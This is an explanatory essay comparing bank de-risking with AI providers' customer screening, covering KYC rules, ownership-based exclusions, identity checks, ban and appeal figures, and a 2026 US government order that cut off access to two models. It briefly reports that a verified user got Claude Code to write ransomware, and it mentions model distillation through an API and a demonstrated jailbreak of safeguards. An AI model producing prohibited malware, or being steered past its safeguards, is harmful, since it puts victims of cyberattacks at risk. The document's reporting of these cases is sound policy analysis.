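# When AI providers refuse business customers, and what bank de-risking shows

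## What does it mean to screen customers, and what is de-risking?

Customer screening is how a company decides whether to serve a customer, on what terms and for how long. Banks have done it for decades because laws against money laundering require them to find out who their customers are and monitor their transactions. AI providers, the companies that develop highly capable AI models and sell access to them, began screening customers more recently. Some of their models can find a flaw in a piece of software and write the code that exploits it. A security firm that wants to use this ability to repair its clients' systems may fill in the same sign-up form as a criminal who wants to break into them. Such an ability is usually called dual-use.

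When a customer looks risky, a company can examine and manage the risk, or it can turn the customer away. Many banks turned customers away, sometimes every customer in an industry at once, and this became known as de-risking. Regulators disliked it partly because a firm that loses its bank account may keep moving money through a channel that nobody monitors. AI providers now refuse some businesses on safety and security grounds, which raises the questions of whether those businesses also go elsewhere and whether it would be safer to accept more of them and monitor them more closely.

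### How a business gets access to a model

Business customers are companies and other organisations that use a model for their own work or build products on it. They can get access in several ways. Large firms often negotiate a contract with the provider. Many others sign up online for the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive an answer. Some buy the same model through a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that also rents out computing power. Many businesses never deal with a provider. For example, a law firm might subscribe to a contract-review tool whose maker pays for the model inside it.

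How a customer buys access to a model largely determines which company knows who they are. Under a direct contract, the provider has a name, an address and a payment record. When the sale runs through a cloud company, some of that information may stay with the cloud company. The provider may know nothing about people who use its model through another firm's product. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had to write rules for this in its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the limits on security work for customers it has vetted. Anthropic says that approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and that work for outside clients falls under separate terms. One of the programme's tiers is not available through third-party platforms.

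A provider can turn a business away at sign-up. It can also give the business access to ordinary models but not the strongest, or reconsider its decision later. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". Cloud companies and makers of AI products have similar powers over their own customers, so a business can lose access to a model because of a decision by a firm two steps up the supply chain.

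All of these are decisions about a customer, which differ from a model's refusal to answer a single request. Such refusals happen all the time to customers in good standing. Helton (2026) gives an example from security work in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work. A filter blocked the request, and the error message invited Helton to apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Helton applied and was approved for dual-use work a few days later.

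The two levels are connected because what a model will answer can depend on what its provider has agreed with the person asking. Anthropic describes the programme as tiers that adjust what the model blocks, and OpenAI also grades access for security customers. But being refused as a customer means losing the service, whereas a blocked request only takes up some of a user's time. The number of blocked prompts therefore doesn't show how many businesses a provider has turned away.

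### How a bank screens a customer

In the United States, the main rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces them. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core duties: identify the customer, identify the people who own it, understand the purpose of the relationship to build a risk profile, and keep monitoring. Due diligence is the industry's term for collecting and assessing these facts. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) links the monitoring to a further duty to report suspicious transactions.

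Harbour Remit, an invented company, is a money transmitter with two shops in Ohio. A money transmitter is a non-bank company that sends money for its clients. Most of Harbour Remit's clients send a few hundred dollars a month to relatives in East Africa. They pay in cash, so Harbour Remit needs a bank that will take the cash and wire the money abroad.

The bank first confirms that Harbour Remit exists by checking its registration papers, address and tax number. Then it identifies the company's owners. In the US, it must usually identify anyone who holds at least a quarter of the shares. The founder holds 60 per cent, a brother 30 and a cousin 10, so the bank must identify the founder and the brother, and the cousin only if the cousin runs the business. Until recently, the bank had to collect these details again whenever Harbour Remit opened another account. FinCEN has relaxed that requirement,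 and on 17 November 2026 it proposed to write the change into the rule itself, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm welcomes the change because asking the same customer the same questions again yields little. Other parts of the proposal would add to the checks. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number, and the rule would confirm that they may ask about immigration status when other risk factors warrant it.

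The bank next asks what the account is for. Harbour Remit tells it to expect cash deposits on most weekdays and wires to two payout partners in Nairobi, totalling about $200,000 a month. The bank will compare later activity with that figure. FinCEN's 2005 *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Providing Banking Services to Money Services Businesses* also sets minimum checks for businesses of this type. The bank applies its ordinary identification programme, confirms that the transmitter has registered with FinCEN, confirms its state licence, finds out whether it acts as an agent for another transmitter, and makes a basic risk assessment. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the agencies behind the guidance, lists the same five steps in its own text. These steps are not onerous for a firm with its papers in order.

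The risk assessment calls for judgement. Cash and foreign wires raise Harbour Remit's risk rating, while small, regular payments and a valid licence lower it. In 2014 FinCEN reminded banks that not all money services businesses are high-risk, and that a bank should assess each one individually and match its controls to the risk. This is called the risk-based approach. If the rating is high, the bank moves to enhanced due diligence, which might mean reading Harbour Remit's anti-laundering manual, visiting the shops and testing a sample of transfers.

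Seven months later, the deposits double and wires start going to a new recipient in Dubai. The bank's software flags the change, and an analyst calls Harbour Remit to ask about it. If the company has a good explanation, for example a contract showing that it bought a competitor's shop, the bank updates the customer profile and continues to serve it. If it doesn't, the bank reports its suspicion to FinCEN. The bank may then tighten the limits on the account, or close the account if it concludes that it cannot control the risk.

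All this takes staff time, and a firm of Harbour Remit's size pays modest fees. The World Bank's *De-risking in the Financial Sector* (2016) describes the pressure as especially strong for clients who bring in little business but carry a significant money-laundering risk.

### Avoiding risk and managing it

Suppose instead that the bank never gets as far as the telephone call. Its directors decide that money transmitters are more trouble than they are worth, and the bank gives notice to all of them, including Harbour Remit, without checking Harbour Remit's licence or record.

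In October 2014, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, defined de-risking as financial institutions ending or restricting business with clients, or categories of clients, "to avoid, rather than manage, risk" (FATF, 2014). Its standards require a bank to drop a customer only case by case, where the bank cannot mitigate the risk. They do not support "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer" without a serious look at the individuals in the class. FATF has since added to this position, including with new guidance on financial inclusion.

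The most important part of the definition is the contrast between avoiding risk and managing it. A bank that manages Harbour Remit's risk keeps the account, pays for the checks and accepts that a bad transfer will occasionally get through; FATF stated that its approach does not imply "zero failure". A bank that avoids the risk ends its own exposure to Harbour Remit, but the risk to everybody else may not fall at all. FATF warned that closures could push people into less regulated or unregulated channels, and the World Bank added that transactions there become harder to monitor. This was only a warning in 2014, and FATF agreed at the same meeting to gather more evidence on how widespread de-risking was and what drove it.

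The definition depends on the bank's motive, but an outsider who sees a closed account cannot easily tell whether the bank assessed the customer before closing it. FATF's list of causes makes this harder because it includes concerns about profit and reputation, and anxiety left over from the global financial crisis. A bank that closes an account because the checks cost more than the fees bring in is probably both avoiding a risk and dropping an unprofitable product. The World Bank avoids the problem by applying the term to banks that end or restrict business with remittance companies and smaller local banks in certain regions, so its figures may not cover the same cases as FATF's definition.

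A company makes a blanket refusal when it turns away every member of a category without assessing each one. Blanket refusal is easier to spot than de-risking, because the rule usually names the category, and it is also narrower. A bank can de-risk a single customer by closing the account at the first sign of trouble, but refusing a customer after a careful review is not de-risking. Similarly, an AI provider that excludes all companies from a given country has made a blanket refusal, whatever its reasons, while one that declines a company after studying its owners and security has not. A provider can also give a company limited access and expand it as evidence about the company builds up. This graduated access is the closest equivalent in AI to managing the risk.

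### How know-your-customer checks reached AI

Bankers call the checks on identity, ownership and purpose "know your customer", or KYC. The idea came to AI through cloud computing. In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, with the aim of stopping hackers who rented American servers. Two years later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for KYC-style checks to make AI developers more accountable.

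*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) followed in October 2023 with a detailed design. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and most developers rent it. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require checks on any customer whose rented computing passed a threshold, and suggested setting it at the amount used to train leading models of the day such as GPT-4. Training a model of that size cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have applied to only a handful of projects. Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they could tell from their billing records when a customer was nearing the threshold, and set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it, without needing to look at the customer's data.

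Above the threshold, the procedure resembles Harbour Remit's. The customer names its directors and owners and describes its purpose in general terms. The cloud company checks the names against government registries, watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, keeps records, and reports customers who match the government's high-risk profile. Officials could order the company to cut a customer off.

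Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on Chinese customers, and their reasons are relevant to refusal in general. Nobody can recall a chip after export, but a cloud company can shut off access at any moment and can see how much each customer uses. They thought that under a ban American firms would lose business, and China would concentrate on its own capability or find access elsewhere. When a refused customer moves to another supplier or channel, this is called displacement. Egan and Heim predicted it but gave no data on customers who had actually moved.

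Egan and Heim drew mostly discouraging lessons from finance. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston brought a sharp rise in reports, along with more evasion by customers. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people broke their payments into smaller ones, which is known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. An AI developer could similarly split a large training run among several cloud companies. Those companies could respond by sharing information about customers, but Egan and Heim noted that this might violate antitrust law because the companies are competitors. They also cited an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expected a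 much lighter burden for AI because so few customers would cross the threshold.

A cloud company can record a customer's stated purpose but will struggle to verify it, especially when its service makes it technically impossible to look at the customer's data. An AI provider is often better placed to check, because the customer's requests pass through its own model.

The US Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), report dealings with foreign persons that could result in the training of large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed out that other industries already had similar duties. The proposal was based on the 2021 order and a second one, which President Biden signed in October 2023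 and Trump revoked in January 2025. The policy tracker behind AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Some of this screening now happens under export controls. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chips to be exported to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule aimed at data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in China,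 Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm advises data centres to review their customer due diligence, and they will need to know who owns their larger customers. But the rule applies because of the customer's home country, which Egan and Heim had treated as one of several signs of risk.

These rules concern companies that rent computing power. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, distinguishes them from checks on businesses that use a finished model in its introduction to the subject. In its example, a genuine security firm asks for help finding weaknesses in a bank's systems so that it can fix them, and an unknown entity in North Korea asks for the same help. The introduction also notes that checks take time and money for both sides, and reduce privacy because a verified name is linked to everything a person has typed.

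By 2026 providers were running such checks, and people compared them to banking. The Intelligence Briefing newsletter post *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* compared identity checks for Claude with the rules for banks. Helton went further and matched three parts of Anthropic's programme to bank screening: a verified identity and organisation for the account, a baseline of normal behaviour against which odd commands stand out, and an extra layer of review for offensive security work. The first and third comparisons fit well. The second is a stretch, because a filter can block a suspicious command without any record of the customer's usual business, whereas the bank flagged Harbour Remit because its deposits had departed from its own history.

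Identity checks cover even less. Anthropic asks the people it verifies for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which establishes who a person is but not who owns the company or how it plans to use the model. Daon, which sells identity checks and would benefit from more of them, objects that a document scanned at sign-up cannot show who is using the account a month later. Helton's experience points to a different gap, because after approval Claude Code wrote ransomware, the software criminals use to lock a victim's files for payment, even though Anthropic's terms still prohibited it.

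## Which businesses do AI providers turn away?

AI providers turn a business away because of where it is, who owns it, what it fails to prove about itself, what it wants to do with a model, or how it has behaved since it got access. A company can replace a blurred document or drop a forbidden project much more easily than it can change its country or shareholders, so refusals based on location or ownership affect careful and careless companies alike.

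### Location and ownership

Anthropic's published list of countries where it offers Claude does not include Russia or China. Its *Commercial Terms* require business customers to follow this list. Anthropic (2024) applies the same limit to customers who buy Claude through Google's cloud, so a company in an excluded country cannot avoid it by buying from Google instead.

Under the list, a Chinese company could still open a subsidiary in a supported country and buy Claude there. Anthropic tried to close this gap on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The announcement bars sales to companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the companies operate. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".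 The companies the rule could affect include ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which cited the Financial Times.

Tern Systems, an invented company, writes warehouse software in Auckland. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list, and all of Tern's staff and clients are there. The founders own 30 per cent of Tern, and a New Zealand holding company owns the other 70 per cent. A manufacturer headquartered in Shenzhen owns 80 per cent of the holding company. The manufacturer's indirect share of Tern is 80 per cent of 70 per cent, or 56 per cent, so Tern cannot use Claude for any purpose.

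If the manufacturer sold some of its shares and kept 60 per cent of the holding company, the same multiplication would give 42 per cent, which is below the limit. But the manufacturer could still outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company could still outvote Tern's founders. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how to count indirect shares. Tern would probably remain excluded, because the general wording about control covers a chain like this one.

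The 2025 wording fits some other cases badly. If a retired engineer in Shanghai owned 60 per cent of Tern directly, the specific example would not apply, because it mentions only companies. A Chinese shareholder with 45 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board would also fall outside the example, even though that shareholder would control the company.

Under the version in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic excludes an entity if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there own a majority stake in it or control it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Both the engineer's company and the one with the Chinese-appointed board would lose access.

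Russian media reported this as a new ban. The business daily Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) called it a tightening and named corporate control as the key change, but noted that Anthropic's documents describe a clarification of existing rules. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) disputed that anything had changed, having found Anthropic's page on supported regions identical to the version dated 12 May 2026. If that is right, Anthropic had already gone beyond its September 2025 wording some months before the headlines. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise presents most of the company's autumn changes as clarifications.

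It is unclear whether the rules exclude companies owned by founders who have emigrated from an unsupported region. EconoTimes refers to owners *in* an unsupported region, and Meduza to owners *from* one, but both are journalists' paraphrases. The difference could determine whether a software company can buy Claude if its majority owner is a Russian who moved to Auckland ten years ago. Meduza also reports that the rules exclude employees of a company registered in an unsupported region, even when they are in a supported one.

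Anthropic may have trouble finding out who owns a customer. To verify an organisation, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for its legal name, address and registration number, and a photo ID from the person who submits them. It does not ask about shareholders, whereas Harbour Remit's bank had to identify everyone with a quarter of the shares. Tern's registration number would lead to a New Zealand company with a New Zealand majority owner, and someone would have to trace the ownership one step further to reach Shenzhen.

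By the definition used for banks, the ownership rule is a blanket refusal. Anthropic has to examine a company's owners to know whether the rule applies, but if the rule applies, no evidence about the company's security or purpose can change the result. The rule excludes companies by ownership, whereas banks dropped lines of business such as money transmission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business".

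### Security, law and rivalry

Anthropic gave several reasons for the ownership rule. On security, it argued that a company controlled by a state such as China could be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its managers want. It feared that such companies would use Claude to build applications that end up serving foreign militaries. It also said the excluded companies could use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

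That last reason is partly commercial, because Anthropic is one of those technology companies. Its terms also protect it from rivals more directly. In 2024, customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud needed Anthropic's approval to use it to build a competing product or train a competing model. The current Usage Policy prohibits training any AI model on Claude's answers without authorisation. A company in California that broke this rule would lose access even if nobody considered it a national security threat.

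An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule could reduce global revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that rivals might win the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic's willingness to lose this revenue is some evidence that it meant what it said about security, but a company that fears being copied might also give up sales now to protect larger sales later. Kommersant reports that the 2026 revision had a financial motive, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and needed to stop earning revenue from customers who broke the regional rules.

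A provider may refuse customers by choice or because a government orders it to. Anthropic attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but it presented the ownership rule as its own decision and named no law that required it. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two of its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). A provider can waive its own policy for a refused customer, but not a government order.

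### Failing an identity or business check

In April 2025, OpenAI began checking organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Each needed a person with a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported OpenAI's explanation that "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that some organisations would not qualify.

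Outsiders suspected that OpenAI also wanted to protect its models from copying. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists theft of intellectual property among the likely reasons, along with blocking developers from hostile countries and linking dangerous prompts to real people. IT Brew cited a Bloomberg report from that January that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be connected to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. An ID check makes such extraction harder to repeat under new names. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the measure a "baby step" because it does little against someone who takes over a verified account.

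According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may now have to provide its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents and an accurate account of its activities or intended use of the models. OpenAI may compare these with public records and run "compliance or risk screening" before it approves the application, declines it or asks for more information. This process is closer to a bank's than the original ID check was, because it covers purpose as well as identity. OpenAI has also tightened the limit on individuals. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who attempt several.

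A consultant who sets up accounts for a dozen small clients would hit that limit without doing anything suspicious. OpenAI says checks can also fail because of expired IDs, missing pages, details that do not match official records or technical faults, or because an organisation does not meet its eligibility requirements. A failed check is therefore poor evidence that a business was dangerous.

A business that fails OpenAI's check keeps its existing access but cannot use the newer models or features that require verification. OpenAI also warns that approval for one product does not guarantee access to another.

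Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, a year after OpenAI. It requires them when a customer wants certain capabilities, during routine platform reviews, and for other safety and compliance reasons. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can also lead to a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The consumer privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 covers the data from these checks, but it does not apply to the Team and Enterprise plans, the developer platform or other services under commercial agreements, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026).

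Microsoft and Google also offer access controls, but these help customers manage their own staff's access and don't help the providers decide which businesses to accept. Microsoft lets customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud set permissions for their staff, and Google gives administrators similar tools for its Gemini app. An insurer could use Microsoft's tools, for example, to lock out an employee on the day of dismissal. Litan told IT Brew that Microsoft's system connects to a company's existing staff accounts, while OpenAI's simpler check verifies the organisation but not its individual users.

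Since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has also required approval for intermediaries that give people direct access to its models, including model routers, which pass each request to one of several models. These intermediaries must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, EconoTimes reports. The rule makes them do part of the screening, and they often know their users better than OpenAI does. If an intermediary fails the review, all its users could lose the access it provides, including those who have broken no rule.

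### Forbidden uses and abuse

A provider can accept a company as a customer and still prohibit the work the company wanted to do. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to everyone who sends text to Claude, including those who reach it through a cloud company or another firm's product. An arms manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll but not for a targeting system. A software company may not use it to build facial recognition for surveillance, and a marketing agency may not use it to write fake reviews or run networks of invented personas.

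For a company with a single product, this can amount to complete refusal. A firm that sells only fake social media accounts has no permitted use for Claude in its main business, even though the policy excludes no industry by name. Anthropic has found commercial firms, state media and government propaganda offices using Claude for this kind of work. The policy allows some other uses under certain conditions. For example, a company that uses Claude to diagnose patients or decide on loans must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the people affected that AI was involved. Anthropic may also agree to different limits with certain government customers if it considers the contract and safeguards adequate.

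Other rules concern behaviour on the platform. Anthropic prohibits using several accounts to avoid detection, returning under a new name after a ban, paying with stolen cards, trying to bypass the model's safeguards, and reselling access without permission. It can respond with a warning, slower service, tighter limits, a suspension or a permanent ban. A request blocked by the automatic filters is not in itself a violation.

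A business that builds on Claude carries some risk from its own users. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bases warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the whole account. The maker of a writing app could therefore receive a warning because of what a few hundred of its users typed. To avoid a suspension, it would have to screen its users for violations and stop those responsible.

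### How many accounts does Anthropic ban?

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), and those for early 2025 come from a later edition of the same report. For the second half of 2025, the figures for appeals and successful appeals come from Anthropic, and the number of bans comes from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which quotes Anthropic's January 2026 page.

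| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |

The number of bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, but we cannot tell from these totals how many businesses Anthropic turned away. The totals do not separate companies from individuals, or show whether a company with 200 users would count once or 200 times. One person with a script can also create thousands of accounts, and Anthropic would ban each of them. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its regional limits, so the same total could include a spammer, a fraudster and a Chinese-owned subsidiary.

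Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, or about one in every 850. If a reversal usually means that the ban was a mistake, this is a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans, and the true number could be much higher. Fewer than 4 per cent of bans led to an appeal. The operator of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but some honest users will also have given up or moved to another service. Anthropic may have rejected some good appeals as well.

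The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision. The period includes the start of identity checks in April, but the totals do not show how many bans followed a check.

### The passport complaints

In October 2026 users began complaining on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected several cases. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. The users said the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit from another country.

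If Anthropic were banning people for their passports, it would be going beyond its published rules. Meduza found no mention of nationality or citizenship in the regional policy, which is about where people are. A passport is poor evidence of where someone is, as the case of the man in New Zealand shows. Anthropic also tells users on a help page that it uses their verification data only to confirm who they are, but elsewhere on that page it gives its "legal and safety obligations" as another purpose.

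The evidence that nationality caused the bans is thin. It comes from people who lost access, and those who passed the check with a Russian passport had less reason to post about it. The bans came immediately after users uploaded their passports, which suggests a link. But Anthropic might have asked these users for identification because something else already looked suspicious, such as a connection from Russia or work for a Russian employer. Some Chinese users passed with Chinese passports and kept their accounts, which also counts against a simple passport rule. EconoTimes describes one user who passed on 31 October and then lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day the revised policy took effect.

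Anthropic has confirmed that it checks identities, that people and companies in Russia and China are ineligible, and that it may ban accounts after verification for various reasons. It had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza reported them on 29 October, and by 12 November it had not said how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed after them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it treats a passport as proof of location, as one signal among many, or as no evidence of location at all.

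Most of these complaints came from individuals, but Anthropic's business verification also requires a photo ID from the person who completes it. If a Russian passport does count against an applicant, a New Zealand company with only New Zealand shareholders could fail because the office manager who completed the verification is Russian.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A business that Anthropic bans can expect to be told that it broke a rule, but not necessarily which one. The letter Anthropic sent to the user in Georgia, which the user published, cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" and said that staff had reviewed them, but did not name the violation. Providers have some reason to be vague, because a fraudster who learns which signal gave an account away can avoid it next time. However, honest customers cannot correct a mistake if they don't know what it was.

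Banned users can log in and submit an appeal form to Anthropic's Safeguards team. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing see the organisation marked as on hold and can press a button to request a review. Anthropic gives no deadline for either process and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can still export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can retrieve. None of these options restores a product that stopped working when its maker lost access to Claude.

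OpenAI explains even less about a failed verification. It gives no further details about individual decisions, and staff cannot manually override the result. Some applicants can retry or appeal, and OpenAI tells them so in the notice or in the product. On OpenAI's community forum, a user named ryanlldridge reported being rejected after sending a screen capture of an ID when OpenAI wanted a photo of the physical card. The settings page still showed a button to start again, but pressing it produced a message saying that verification was not available to the organisation. Another post in reply said that a rejected organisation can become ineligible to try again.

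## What happened when the US government limited access in 2026?

Anthropic's ownership rule and OpenAI's identity checks are company policies, but in June 2026 the US government itself limited access to two Anthropic models. In response, Anthropic withdrew them from all customers worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its newest models to only about 20 customers, all approved by the government. Nobody had assessed most of the businesses left without access to these models.

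### From a voluntary scheme to an order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer that joined could ask officials whether a model's hacking ability passed a classified threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other organisations, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get access next. The order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

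A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling an attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

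At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

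### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

Unlike the ownership rule, which depends on facts about a company, Lutnick's order depended on facts about each person using the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" in export law covers anyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, as well as entities incorporated elsewhere. A German engineer with a green card, which gives permanent residence, could therefore use Fable 5 in a Chicago office, but a German colleague in the same office on a temporary work visa could not.

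Suppose the Chicago firm has 300 employees and a direct contract with Anthropic. To keep serving it lawfully, Anthropic would need a list of everyone at the firm who could reach the model, with each person's citizenship or residence status. The list would have to include any contractors and foreign affiliates' staff who used the firm's systems, and Anthropic would have to update it whenever somebody joined or a visa changed.

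Even a complete staff list would not be enough if the firm had built Fable 5 into its software. API requests come from the firm's program, so Anthropic may not be able to tell which person prompted them or whether an automated agent sent them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business customers that the restriction could reach internal tools, agents and any system that passed prompts or code to the models. If a business customer offered a chatbot to the public, its own clients' nationalities would matter too.

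Anthropic's identity checks did little to show which users were citizens or permanent residents, because a photo ID from one representative of a 300-person company doesn't cover the other 299 employees. Many driving licences don't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder also has a green card. With more notice, Anthropic could have asked companies to certify that only citizens and permanent residents would use the models, but it would then have relied on each customer's records while facing the penalties itself.

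Customers lost access to Fable 5 for different reasons. A company in Toronto lost it because the government's order covered the company. A clinic in Texas whose staff were all American lost it because Anthropic could not distinguish the clinic from customers the order covered. Anthropic had not judged either customer dangerous. The clinic's position is close to that of a money transmitter whose bank drops it because compliance checks cost too much, except that Anthropic had to meet a government deadline.

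### Is a model's answer an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a company's product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, tell that particular company that it needs a licence. Officials call this notice an "is-informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

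The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The law firm Mayer Brown called that reach unprecedented. It also pointed to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Companies had relied on these opinions for years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

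Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a foreign developer could use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak. Export rules do not treat showing a foreign national the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and thought the authority at least plausible. Rozenshtein thought the best fit was a control on the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The November 2026 rule on data centres avoids this difficulty because it requires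 a BIS licence to ship the chips.

### The dispute over the security risk

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. As Rozenshtein relates it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a last resort.

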